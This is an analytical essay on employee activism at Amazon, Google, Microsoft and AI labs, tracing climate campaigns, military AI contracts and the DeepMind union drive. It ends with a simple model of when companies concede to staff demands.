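Amazon employees tried persuasion first. In December 2018, 28 current and former employees filed a shareholder resolution, a proposal that shareholders vote on at the company's annual meeting. It asked Amazon to report on how it would reduce its dependence on fossil fuels and prepare for disruption from climate change. According to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Thousands of Amazon Employees Sign Open Letter Asking for a Company-Wide Plan*, the group met Amazon's leaders several times and asked the board to support the resolution. The leaders declined and said the board would print a statement opposing it on the ballot.

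The group went public in April 2019 with an open letter to Amazon's board and its chief executive at the time, Jeff Bezos. More than 3,500 employees signed in under 48 hours, and the total later passed 8,000. The signatories wanted Amazon to give up fossil fuels completely instead of relying on carbon offsets (payments for cutting or absorbing emissions elsewhere). They also wanted the company's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services, to stop building tools that help oil and gas companies find and extract more fuel.

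In a statement printed by Gizmodo, Amazon replied that it already had a long-term commitment to run its global infrastructure entirely on renewable energy. It had also recently promised to make half of its shipments "net zero" by 2030, meaning it would cancel out any carbon it still emitted. The group claimed that promise as an early result of staff pressure, on the evidence that it came after the resolution.

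Shareholders voted on 22 May. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2019), a filing with the US financial regulator, records 101.7 million votes for the resolution, 227.6 million against and 12.7 million abstentions. The resolution won 29.75% if abstentions count as opposition, as Amazon counts them, and about 31% if they are excluded. The employees calculated that it would have won 41% without the shares of Bezos, who held about 16% of the company. According to their statement, published by GeekWire, no resolution opposed by the board had ever passed, so they had little reason to expect a win.

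The result showed that many investors shared the employees' concern. Two years earlier, a proposal to tie executives' pay to sustainability had won less than 5% of the vote. But investors were generally restless in 2019. A similar pay proposal won 19% that day, and two resolutions on other subjects did better than the climate resolution. The employees also had the support of Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services, the two largest firms that advise big investors on how to vote. Those firms may well have swayed more shares than the 7,600 staff who had signed the letter by then.

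Next, more than 1,000 Amazon employees planned to walk out on 20 September as part of a global climate strike. On 19 September Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, a commitment to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. Amazon (2019) also promised to use only renewable energy by 2030, ordered 100,000 electric delivery vehicles and put $100 million into reforestation. "We're done being in the middle of the herd on this issue," Bezos said, according to Shelf Awareness' *Amazon Co-founds 'The Climate Pledge'* (2019). Almost 1,800 Amazon employees walked out anyway.

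The pledge gave the employees a company-wide goal, which Amazon's leaders had declined to promise in the spring, but it did not meet all of the letter's demands. The letter had opposed offsetting emissions, which a company can do to help reach net zero. In 2025 the group was still asking Amazon to stop building custom tools for oil and gas companies.

It is harder to say how much the employees influenced the pledge. Amazon now traces its long-term plan to a 2015 planning meeting where staff first suggested net-zero goals. This is the company's own account, given years later, but other evidence also suggests that a climate target was likely. On the day of the announcement, Sturcken (2019) noted in *Jeff Bezos' "Climate Pledge" is, at last, a milestone step forward* that Walmart, McDonald's and others had already spent years carrying out ambitious plans to cut emissions. Amazon must also have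 begun work on an order for 100,000 vehicles well before the week of the strike. It would probably have set a target within a few years anyway. The campaign most likely led Amazon to set the target sooner and perhaps made it more ambitious, and the planned walkout best explains why Amazon announced the pledge on that day.

Fortune (2020) reported that more than 300 employees continued the group's campaign in January 2020 by criticising Amazon's climate record under their own names and job titles, despite a company policy that they said put their jobs at risk. Amazon dismissed two of the group's leaders, Maren Costa and Emily Cunningham, that April.

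### Amazon's emissions since the pledge

Amazon emitted 80.85 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to its latest sustainability report. That was 16% more than in 2024 and 58% more than in 2019 (Transport Topics, *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025*). To reach net zero on time, the company would have to cut or offset an average of 5.4 million tons a year for 15 years.

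The company prefers to measure emissions against revenue. Revenue grew by 156% between 2019 and 2025, so emissions per dollar fell by 38% (1.58 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 0.62). Amazon says it expected emissions to rise before they fell. But emissions per dollar rose by 3% in 2025, the first increase since the company began tracking them in 2019, according to *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026). Growth alone therefore can't explain the higher total. Kara Hurst, Amazon's sustainability chief, told McDonnell that building data centres would keep pushing emissions up for years, though she still expected to meet the 2040 goal.

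Amazon has done better on the more specific promises. It had 52,700 electric delivery vans on the road by the end of 2025, a little over half of what it promised for 2030. It also says it has matched all of its electricity use with renewable energy for three years running, well ahead of its original deadline. Matching is a weaker standard than it sounds, because a company can buy renewable power in one place to balance what it uses in another, while the grid that supplies its data centre still burns gas.

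The pledge is not empty, since Amazon has spent heavily on carrying it out. But the goal that employees cared about most is 14 years away, so the company can fall behind for years before anyone can say it broke its word. Yearly limits would have given employees something to check much earlier.

### The 2025 letter on AI

In late November 2025 the same group published a letter to Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor as chief executive, attacking Amazon's "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development". HR Grapevine's *'Staggering damage'* (2025) reports that the organisers began quietly collecting signatures in October, the month Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and then published the signatories' job titles without their names.

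The letter made three demands, which Amazon Employees for Climate Justice has published in full. The first was that Amazon power every data centre around the clock with new, local renewable energy, which would close the loophole in "matching". The second was that it give working groups of non-managers significant control over whether and how their departments use AI, and over any resulting layoffs. The third was that it not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

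The number of employees who signed the open letter rose from just over 1,000 at publication to 1,235, alongside 4,034 outside supporters. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, puts Amazon's workforce at about 1.53 million, so fewer than one employee in a thousand signed. The 2019 letter had drawn at least six times as many, and its signatories gave their names. Anonymity protects people, but it makes a threat to leave less credible because managers can't tell whom they might lose. The job titles partly make up for this by showing that the signatories include principal engineers, several directors, and staff from Amazon's AI and sustainability teams.

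Amazon made no concessions in its reply. A spokesman told Paoli it was "categorically false" that the company had abandoned its climate goals, and pointed to two nuclear energy agreements and more than 600 renewable energy projects. On the job cuts, he referred to an earlier memo about the need to innovate faster. Fortune (2026) reported that the group was still asking for local renewable power and working groups in June 2026.

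Investors were a less promising source of support than in 2019. At Amazon's annual meeting in May 2025, a proposal for a different kind of emissions reporting won about 14% of the vote, based on figures in FinancialReports (2025). The proposal that won 30% in 2019 was for something else, so the results are only roughly comparable.

So far Amazon seems to have done what it would have done without the letter. It was already buying clean energy on a huge scale, so further purchases would be weak evidence that the employees influenced it. A real concession would be, for example, delaying a data centre until local renewable power was available, or letting a working group stop a department from adopting an AI tool. The letter said Amazon's emissions had grown by roughly 35% since 2019, and seven months later the company's own figure was 58%.

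The demand for working groups resembles the Google organisers' request for a seat on the board, which Google never answered. Both would have given employees a lasting say in decisions. Google and Amazon were much more willing to change a particular policy or set a distant goal than to let staff help decide future policies.

### Who organises, and over what

The employees behind these campaigns were often well paid. Median pay at Google was almost $200,000 in 2019, and Knapp argued that tech workers earn enough to be "uniquely privileged to take strong ethical stances". On this view, employees protest about climate change or military work because they have few complaints of their own and could easily find another job.

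For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers, including engineers, customer support staff and a few gig workers, from 28 American workplaces for about 90 minutes each. The interviewees described fragmented and unstable jobs that made organising harder, contrary to the industry's reputation for privilege. Their reasons for organising included layoffs, unethical practices at work, and the wish for better pay and benefits.

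The same employees often raise both ethical and economic complaints. Sum and colleagues cite research suggesting that taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicts whether tech workers also join labour organising. Employees may learn organising skills in one campaign and use them in the next, or some people may be more willing to join both. Events at Google give some support to the first explanation. After the walkout, one group of walkout organisers helped contract workers in Pittsburgh with their union campaign, and full-time staff began to discuss a union of their own. The 2025 Amazon letter complained about both job losses and carbon emissions.

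The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found people through social media, personal contacts, an online group for tech workers and a conference on organising, so they mostly reached committed activists. They didn't speak to anyone who had considered signing a petition and decided against it. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they left out some results that employers might use against organisers.

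Foreign staff on H-1B visas, who make up a significant part of the American technology workforce, have a particular reason to stay silent because their visas depend on their jobs. A company that judges employee support for a petition by the number of signatures will therefore probably underestimate it.

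## Military contracts: commitments won, narrowed and withdrawn

Google employees had already won concessions from management in 2018 before they walked out that November. In the spring, thousands of them had protested against Project Maven, the company's drone-video contract with the US Department of Defense. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse and would not build AI for weapons. It dropped the weapons pledge less than seven years later. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work, although more than 600 employees had asked it to refuse.

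### Project Maven

Military drones record far more video than analysts can watch. Under Project Maven, software would pick out objects in the video, such as vehicles and people, for a human to examine. Google supplied image-recognition software and described its use as non-offensive. Employees who objected thought this description meant little, since finding people on video is often the first step towards striking them.

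Belfield recounts that the project became public in March 2018 and that 3,000 employees had signed an open letter against it by April. They asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work and to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned, Gizmodo reported at the time. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran into 2019, and published a set of AI Principles.

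The leak to the press and the letter reinforced each other, as Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum describe in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021). Managers could have waited out the objections more easily if employees had raised them only on internal mailing lists. Belfield contrasts Google with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on a few large clients and needs the public's goodwill much less.

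Belfield also analyses the dispute in terms of "veto players", people or groups whose agreement is necessary for any change. The engineers were veto players because Maven required them to build something new, and many of them refused. Google's managers and the Pentagon seem to have believed that only the two of them had to agree.

Staff pressure explains this decision better than any other cause. No law required Google to leave, and the customer wanted the work to continue. The contract was also small for a company of Google's size, which made it easier to leave. The programme continued with other contractors. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the US military has used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

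### The weapons pledge

A general rule could save employees from discovering and fighting each contract separately. In August 2018, after learning about Google's planned censored search engine for China, two anonymous employees emailed colleagues to complain of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted in Belfield).

The AI Principles seemed to provide such a rule. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, quotes them in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google promised not to build AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

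This was less than the letter had asked for. When Pichai published the principles, he said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge also left room for general products such as file storage, which an army may use but whose principal purpose is not to injure people. The signatories had asked Google to enforce its policy as well as write one, and the company kept responsibility for enforcement.

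In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner's longer account from 2026, attributes the withdrawal to Google's principles. At the time, Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications that parts of the contract required. The missing certifications would have hurt its bid even if nobody had protested, so JEDI is weaker evidence of staff influence than Maven.

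When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, the sale agreement ruled out military or intelligence use of any DeepMind technology, according to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed as individuals.

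### Google returns to military work

Google soon took on other government contracts that the pledge did not clearly forbid. In 2021 it won a share of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders under a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The Maven protest kept Google away from one kind of work for several years, but Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* is wrong to claim that it kept the company out of Pentagon deals until 2026.

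Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, observes that AI workers' resistance to military work seemed to have lessened by 2025. Some of her evidence comes from outside the academic literature, and it predates the disputes of 2026. The apparent decline may also reflect fewer occasions for protest, because a general cloud contract gives employees much less to object to than a contract for drone software.

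On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote a company post announcing the update, although Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* describes the removal as quiet. In the post, Google argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Google would now judge each project by whether its overall benefits were likely to substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

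Google's case has some merit. A ban on products designed as weapons is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can draft an officer's emails and summarise intelligence reports, than to software built for one purpose. But Google could have rewritten the ban to cover uses instead of products. Anthropic took that approach in its Pentagon contract, which excluded lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

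Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they won't be talked out of it when the benefits look attractive. He is right about the text, because before February 2025 an employee could compare a proposed weapon with a published ban, and afterwards there was only management's estimate of costs and benefits.

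### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft took a more restrictive step the same year. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service already prohibited.

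Employees had been protesting for more than a year by then. The group No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, had circulated petitions, interrupted company events and occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft had dismissed several of those involved. In May 2025 the company had said it found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It changed its position on the surveillance services only after journalists published specific evidence, and Smith publicly credited their reporting.

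The protesters probably made that evidence harder to ignore, because Microsoft couldn't easily let the story fade while its staff were camping in its offices. Some investors were also asking questions. But the decision fell far short of the group's demand that Microsoft end all its work for the Israeli military, and the company continued to supply other services, including cybersecurity.

Google made a new promise in 2018, whereas Microsoft enforced a condition of sale that already applied to its customers, after someone outside the company showed that a customer was probably breaking it. Such a condition can work well if the company keeps it and evidence of misuse becomes public, but neither is likely with classified work for the US government.

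### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", which meant that suppliers could not prohibit any use the law allowed. Anthropic's existing contract barred lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon told the company to drop those limits by a Friday afternoon or be designated a "supply chain risk". The label threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that does business with the military.

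Employees at several labs doubted that the word "lawful" offered much reassurance. In a message to colleagues, Turner pointed out that much mass surveillance is legal because legislators wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyse everyone's data at once. The Pentagon also considered its killing of more than 150 people on boats off Venezuela lawful, though Turner thought most of them were probably innocent fishermen.

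Anthropic's leaders refused, the government applied the label, and the company sued. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to contracts similar to the one Google eventually signed.

OpenAI announced its deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. By then, several hundred Google employees and a smaller number at OpenAI had signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. The signers feared that the Pentagon would win over each company by telling it that the others were about to agree. OpenAI said its contract protected the limits that Anthropic had insisted on, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

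Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed and said it would add language against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Staff criticism was probably one cause of the change, but many customers were also deleting ChatGPT in protest, and journalists were examining the contract line by line. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned anyway.

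Some employees defended the deal. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that critics focused too much on the contract's wording and that how a company deploys a model matters more. If the military can reach the model only through OpenAI's cloud, she said, it cannot build the model directly into a weapon or a sensor, and OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards.

Google's managers gave their staff a similar reassurance about "API access", in which a customer sends requests to a model without holding a copy of it. Turner doubted that this would protect anyone, because he guessed that Google would install servers inside the military's secure network, where Google's staff could not see the requests. If so, Mulligan's argument may hold for OpenAI's arrangement but not for Google's. Whether it holds depends on technical details that the public mostly cannot see.

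An employee could object to these contracts and still support some defence work. Turner was willing to support uses such as missile defence, and he signed the April letter against classified contracts even though he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

### One researcher's campaign inside Google

Turner began his campaign in January, after federal immigration officers shot and killed two people. He was looking for a way to end Google's cloud contracts with the agencies involved, and a petition to do so had already failed. He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but would hate to lose a few of its most valuable people, so he decided to concentrate on Dean, who also helped lead the company's Gemini models.

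When the Pentagon dispute broke out, Turner shifted his attention to it. With help from friends, he collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on an internal petition asking Dean to oppose a bad deal. He found likely signatories by checking who had reacted with a heart to his messages in a DeepMind discussion channel. In March he persuaded Dean to sign an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Eighteen DeepMind employees signed it, and Turner had recruited eight of them.

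The brief had an effect in Washington. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the new signatures had added to their worries. Google had given way to its staff once and might do so again. Turner reasonably takes some credit for the officials' reluctance. But these worries also gave Google's managers a reason to prove that the company was dependable, which may have made them more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

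Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. It would have barred choosing targets without human control and profiling people indiscriminately, and would have set up a seven-member body to review contracts. Google's cloud division would hold two seats, and a review could delay a deal by at most ten days. Managers could overrule the body, but they would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. They could also abolish it after giving notice and revealing any outstanding findings.

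On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer his message. When he asked again, one of them passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited but said a response would take months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He had heard nothing more by 27 April, when the press reported that Google had signed. This is Turner's account, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, though in that case Google could have walked away.

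Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, drawing on a report in The Information, describes the agreement as excluding domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto the government's decisions about use, and Turner adds that the limits are written as things the military "should not" do, which he reads as non-binding. On that reading, the limits do very little to constrain the military.

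Google reportedly stopped bidding for a separate drone contract after an internal ethics review. That review could work because the project's military purpose was obvious. Under a general agreement for any lawful use, the military does not have to submit each new use to Google, so reviewers may never see uses they would reject.

Hassabis has a considered reason for staying in such a position. He first wanted a legal structure that would keep DeepMind's technology safe without anyone having to trust Google, but Pichai refused. Hassabis then concluded that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis anyway, and that he could do more by earning trust and taking part in decisions. Turner replies that an insider faces the same crisis with less transparency and more to lose, including shares and friendships. The Pentagon contract supports Turner, since it was the sort of decision Hassabis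 had stayed to influence. Hassabis may still have prevented something worse that outsiders never heard about.

The signers of the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons now had to decide what it required. They could argue that selling a general model that a customer might put into a weapon differs from supporting the weapon. Turner thinks this argument fails when the customer openly wants such weapons and the seller has given up the right to refuse. He left on 9 June, and at the time he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the contract.

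The research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power efficiently through the electricity grid, and she objected to Google's work for both the American and the Israeli military. She first protested alone, using sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after news of the Pentagon contract.

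### Why the pledge did not hold

Google wrote the weapons pledge, interpreted it and could delete it. Employees had no right to sue over the pledge because they had signed no agreement with the company about it. DeepMind's sale agreement looks firmer because it was a contract, but the founders, who had the best claim to enforce it, had become Google executives.

By 2025 few Google employees had a personal reason to defend the pledge. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 by 2026, so more than half must have joined after the Maven protest. They had risked nothing for the pledge, and many joined when the company already sold cloud services to armies. Some of the best-known organisers of 2018 had also left. About 3.5% of the workforce signed the Maven letter, and roughly 0.3% signed the letter of April 2026. Part of that fall may be due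 to timing, because the second letter seems to have circulated only shortly before Google signed the contract.

The timing of the removal also helped Google. When it dropped its ban in February 2025, employees had no particular contract to oppose, and it is difficult to strike over a change of wording on a website. By the time of the Pentagon deal 14 months later, staff could not accuse managers of breaking the company's published principles and had to persuade them to restore a limit they had already decided to drop.

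Refusing military work had become riskier for Google. When it left Maven, it lost one modest contract and some goodwill. By 2026 the government was threatening to punish suppliers that refused its terms, as Anthropic had found, and Google was also facing antitrust cases brought by the Department of Justice. Several competitors had agreed to similar terms, so the Pentagon would still have had AI if Google had refused. Truthout quotes Google as being "proud" to support national security, whereas in 2018 management had been on the defensive about the same kind of work.

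The technology had also changed. Maven needed engineers to adapt software for the military, and they could withhold that work. But an engineer who improves the reasoning of a model such as Gemini for ordinary customers also improves it for the Pentagon, without being asked to join a military project. To withhold her labour from the military, she would have to stop improving Google's main product. In 2020 Belfield warned that staff could lose bargaining power if AI companies moved from research towards deploying finished systems, because the companies might then need fewer highly skilled people. The best researchers are still scarce in 2026, but they have no separate military work to refuse.

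Restoring the old sentence would not fix most of these problems. Even a strict contractual limit is hard to enforce when the supplier can't see what a customer does on a classified network. According to Turner, Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, his company's model played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that managers cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. Legislation would be the most dependable of these, but the government that would have to pass it is also the customer.

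### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind employees in London are trying to win a lasting say by forming a union. On 5 May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of around 1,000 staff. Among CWU members at DeepMind, 98% had voted in favour, but that result doesn't measure support among their colleagues. A spokesperson stressed to Fortune that employees as a whole had not voted on whether to unionise.

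The organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI and to restore the scrapped commitment on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly reported that staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. This would give the engineer, who had no military task to refuse, other work to withhold, though both sides would lose much more.

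Google DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In November Google UK let a different union, Prospect, speak to its employees, as a new law required. This arrangement excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

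When Steinhorn (2026) described the campaign in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December, staff had yet to hold a formal vote. The office had grown to about 1,200 people, and the organisers hoped that more than half would vote, though they needed only a majority of those voting to win. Management had first argued, unsuccessfully, that unions were undemocratic. It now maintained that staff could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and not over the company's choice of contracts and technologies.

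Under British law, a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure gains a right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but it needs the employer's agreement to negotiate over anything else. Even if the organisers won the vote, they would still have to persuade Google to discuss weapons. Any collective agreement would be legally binding only if the parties said so in writing.

A right to refuse particular work may be the most promising of the employees' demands, because Google could write it into each employment contract. An employee could then enforce it in court, and Google could not remove it by editing a web page. The clause would protect the employee from having to build a weapon, but Google could still give the work to someone else.

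## The conditions under which companies give way

Managers can usually refuse what their employees ask for, so employees win mostly when refusing looks more expensive than agreeing. A simple inequality describes the decision. A company gives way when

N × R + H > F + D

The left side is the expected cost of refusing. N is the number of people who would leave only if the company refused, and R is the average cost of replacing each of them, including the work lost before the replacement is fully productive. H is the harm to hiring and reputation, for example when candidates turn down offers or customers cancel subscriptions. On the right side, F is the profit the company gives up by agreeing, and D is the expected cost of the further demands that agreeing encourages.

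Managers have to guess these amounts in advance, and few write the sum down. D can determine whether a company gives way even when a demand costs almost nothing to meet. A staff seat on Google's board would have cost very little money, but it would have let employees make demands from within the board for years.

### A cheap benefit and a delayed product

Suppose the staff of an AI company make two demands, one for a new benefit and one for a three-month product delay so the safety team can finish its tests. The numbers in the table are invented.

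| Term | New benefit | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Extra leavers if the company refuses (N) | 20 | 100 |
| Cost of replacing each (R) | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Harm to hiring and reputation (H) | $5 million | $50 million |
| Total cost of refusing | $15 million | $100 million |
| Profit forgone (F) | $2 million | $300 million |
| Further demands (D) | $3 million | $50 million |
| Total cost of conceding | $5 million | $350 million |
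| Decision | Concede | Refuse |

The staff in this example care much more about the delay than about the benefit. Five times as many would leave over the delay, and the harm to hiring and reputation would be ten times as great. The company still refuses the delay, because it would cost 150 times as much profit as the benefit.

Resignations alone would reverse that answer only if more than 600 people left. The original 100 would be enough if each cost more than $3 million to replace, which might be true of a lab's leading researchers but not of its average engineer. The staff could also ask for less. A two-week delay would cost the company about $46 million, and it would come out slightly ahead by agreeing, even if it still expected later demands to cost it $50 million.

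A good argument can also change the answer. If the tests would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by three percentage points, they would save the company an expected $300 million, offsetting the forgone profit. Managers who believed this would delay the launch without any threat from staff. But this calculation includes only the company's own losses. Harm to other people counts only if courts, regulators or customers would make the company pay for it, or if managers care about it for its own sake.

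Actual partner benefits resembled the first column. *Predictors of the Adoption of LGBT‐Friendly HR Policies* reports that on average only about 1% of employees use partner health coverage, and that companies were more willing to adopt such policies when they had a realistic idea of the cost.

### Scarce skills

Employees with rare skills raise R. In 2020 Belfield cited reports that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. He argued that a lab could not keep operating with a skeleton crew, as some businesses can during a strike. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were scarce, and some of his own researchers later did.

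Belfield found estimates of the world's AI talent ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people, so it was unclear how scarce they were. He also expected universities to train many more. Labs may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Employees with scarce skills have leverage only if they might leave. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most nevertheless said they would ignore the problem when work put them in a compromising position. A manager who knows this may well discount talk of resignations, at least until someone resigns.

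Companies can also weaken the threat by changing whom they employ. Sum and colleagues describe how American technology companies have moved service and computing jobs to subcontractors, whose staff are cheaper and easier to replace. Recent layoffs have included engineers as well as support staff, so an engineer thinking of leaving may find fewer openings than in 2018.

Some broader evidence suggests that educated workforces get more of what they want. Smith School of Business' *What Drives Corporate LGBTQ+ Policies?* reports that companies with better-educated staff had policies friendlier to gay and transgender people. The scarcity of such workers could explain this, but so could the more liberal attitudes that often go with education.

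### Support at the top

A senior signatory affects several terms at once. She costs more to replace, her departure may persuade others to leave, and managers can't easily claim that she doesn't understand the business. Alex Turner concentrated on winning over Jeff Dean at Google for these reasons. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and mixed, however. Amazon conceded nothing after several directors signed the 2025 Amazon letter on AI, although they did so anonymously.

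Researchers have studied chief executives more thoroughly. *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure* (Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick, 2014) examined when gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender employees formed groups at major American companies between 1985 and 2004. Forming a group was risky for most of that time, so employees had reason to look for signs of how management would react. The paper used chief executives' political donations to measure how liberal they were, and found strong evidence that groups were more likely to form under liberal chief executives.

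The effect was stronger where the chief executive was more powerful, where the workforce was more conservative, and when the movement was young. This fits the idea that employees were judging their risk, because a friendly chief executive matters most to an employee whose colleagues may be hostile and who has few examples from other companies to go by.

However, this study measured whether a group formed, and a group may form and then get nothing. *CEO political liberalism, stakeholders, and firms' support for LGBT employees (2022)* comes closer to measuring concessions. In a sample of Fortune 500 companies, liberal chief executives were more likely to introduce policies that supported LGBT employees, and the strength of the effect depended on the board, the other top managers and the staff.

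A chief executive's private politics can be a poor guide to what they say in public. Homroy and Gangopadhyay, in *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets*, found that chief executives who donated to Republicans often made liberal-leaning statements on social issues. They also found that chief executives were more likely to speak out when their employees leaned towards the Democrats. Some apparent sympathy among chief executives may therefore be a response to pressure from employees.

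Anna McKean and Brayden King tested whether leaders or employees have more influence on a company's activism. Kellogg Insight's *What Drives Corporate Activism?* (2025) describes their study of 1,328 public companies in the United States, 118 of which had signed at least one of four letters supporting progressive causes in 2016 and 2017. Liberal chief executives, top managers and employees each had no measurable effect on their own. Companies were more likely to sign, by 14%, only when top managers and employees were both liberal.

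If that 14% is a relative increase, the effect is small. About 8.9% of all the companies signed a letter, and a 14% increase would raise that to only about 10.1%. A company also gives up much less by signing a letter than by cancelling a product. The study is still useful to employees who hope a friendly chief executive will be enough, because agreement between the chief executive and the staff made no difference when the other top managers did not share their views.

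### The politics of the workforce

The best large study of concessions, *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism* (Gupta and Briscoe, 2020), covers 558 protests of many kinds, including those by outsiders, against Fortune 500 companies from 2001 to 2015. It used newspaper articles to record the protests and employees' campaign donations to estimate each company's political leaning. Companies with liberal workforces conceded more often, even after the study controlled for whether the protesters' cause was liberal or conservative.

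Employees' politics mattered more when they worked close to headquarters. Briscoe's explanation in *Companies' political leanings influence engagement with activists (2019)* is that an executive who has to walk past the staff every day is more inclined to go along with their general mood. A workforce's politics also mattered more when they differed from those of the surrounding community or industry, perhaps because such employees are more aware of what they have in common.

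Gupta and Briscoe argue that these companies conceded because their decision makers found the activists' claims reasonable, not necessarily because they felt threatened. The data can't fully separate these explanations, because liberal employees may also be more willing to quit or embarrass a company that refuses a liberal cause, which would raise N and H. Donations are also an imperfect measure of employees' politics, since many employees never give money to a politician.

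It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI labs. Much of a lab's research staff works in one or two offices, which should give the staff more influence. But many of those offices are in and around San Francisco, where liberal workforces are common. Staff also disagree about AI safety in ways that don't match party politics, so a lab full of Democratic donors might have no common view on delaying a model.

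### Staff with responsibility but little authority

Many technology companies employ responsible-AI staff to raise ethical concerns. If these staff could get harmful products changed, their colleagues would have less need of petitions. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about this work in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most were doing it or had done it at technology companies.

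Product teams were generally friendly to ethics staff, but company leaders often failed to give those staff authority. The companies organised their work around launches, so they were likely to ignore advice that would have delayed one. Managers rewarded results they could count, and ethics specialists can rarely count the harms they have prevented. These staff relied on relationships instead of formal power, and frequent reorganisations broke those relationships up, so they often had to start persuading new colleagues.

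The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been more frustrated than most, or freer to talk. But Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond the 25 interviews.

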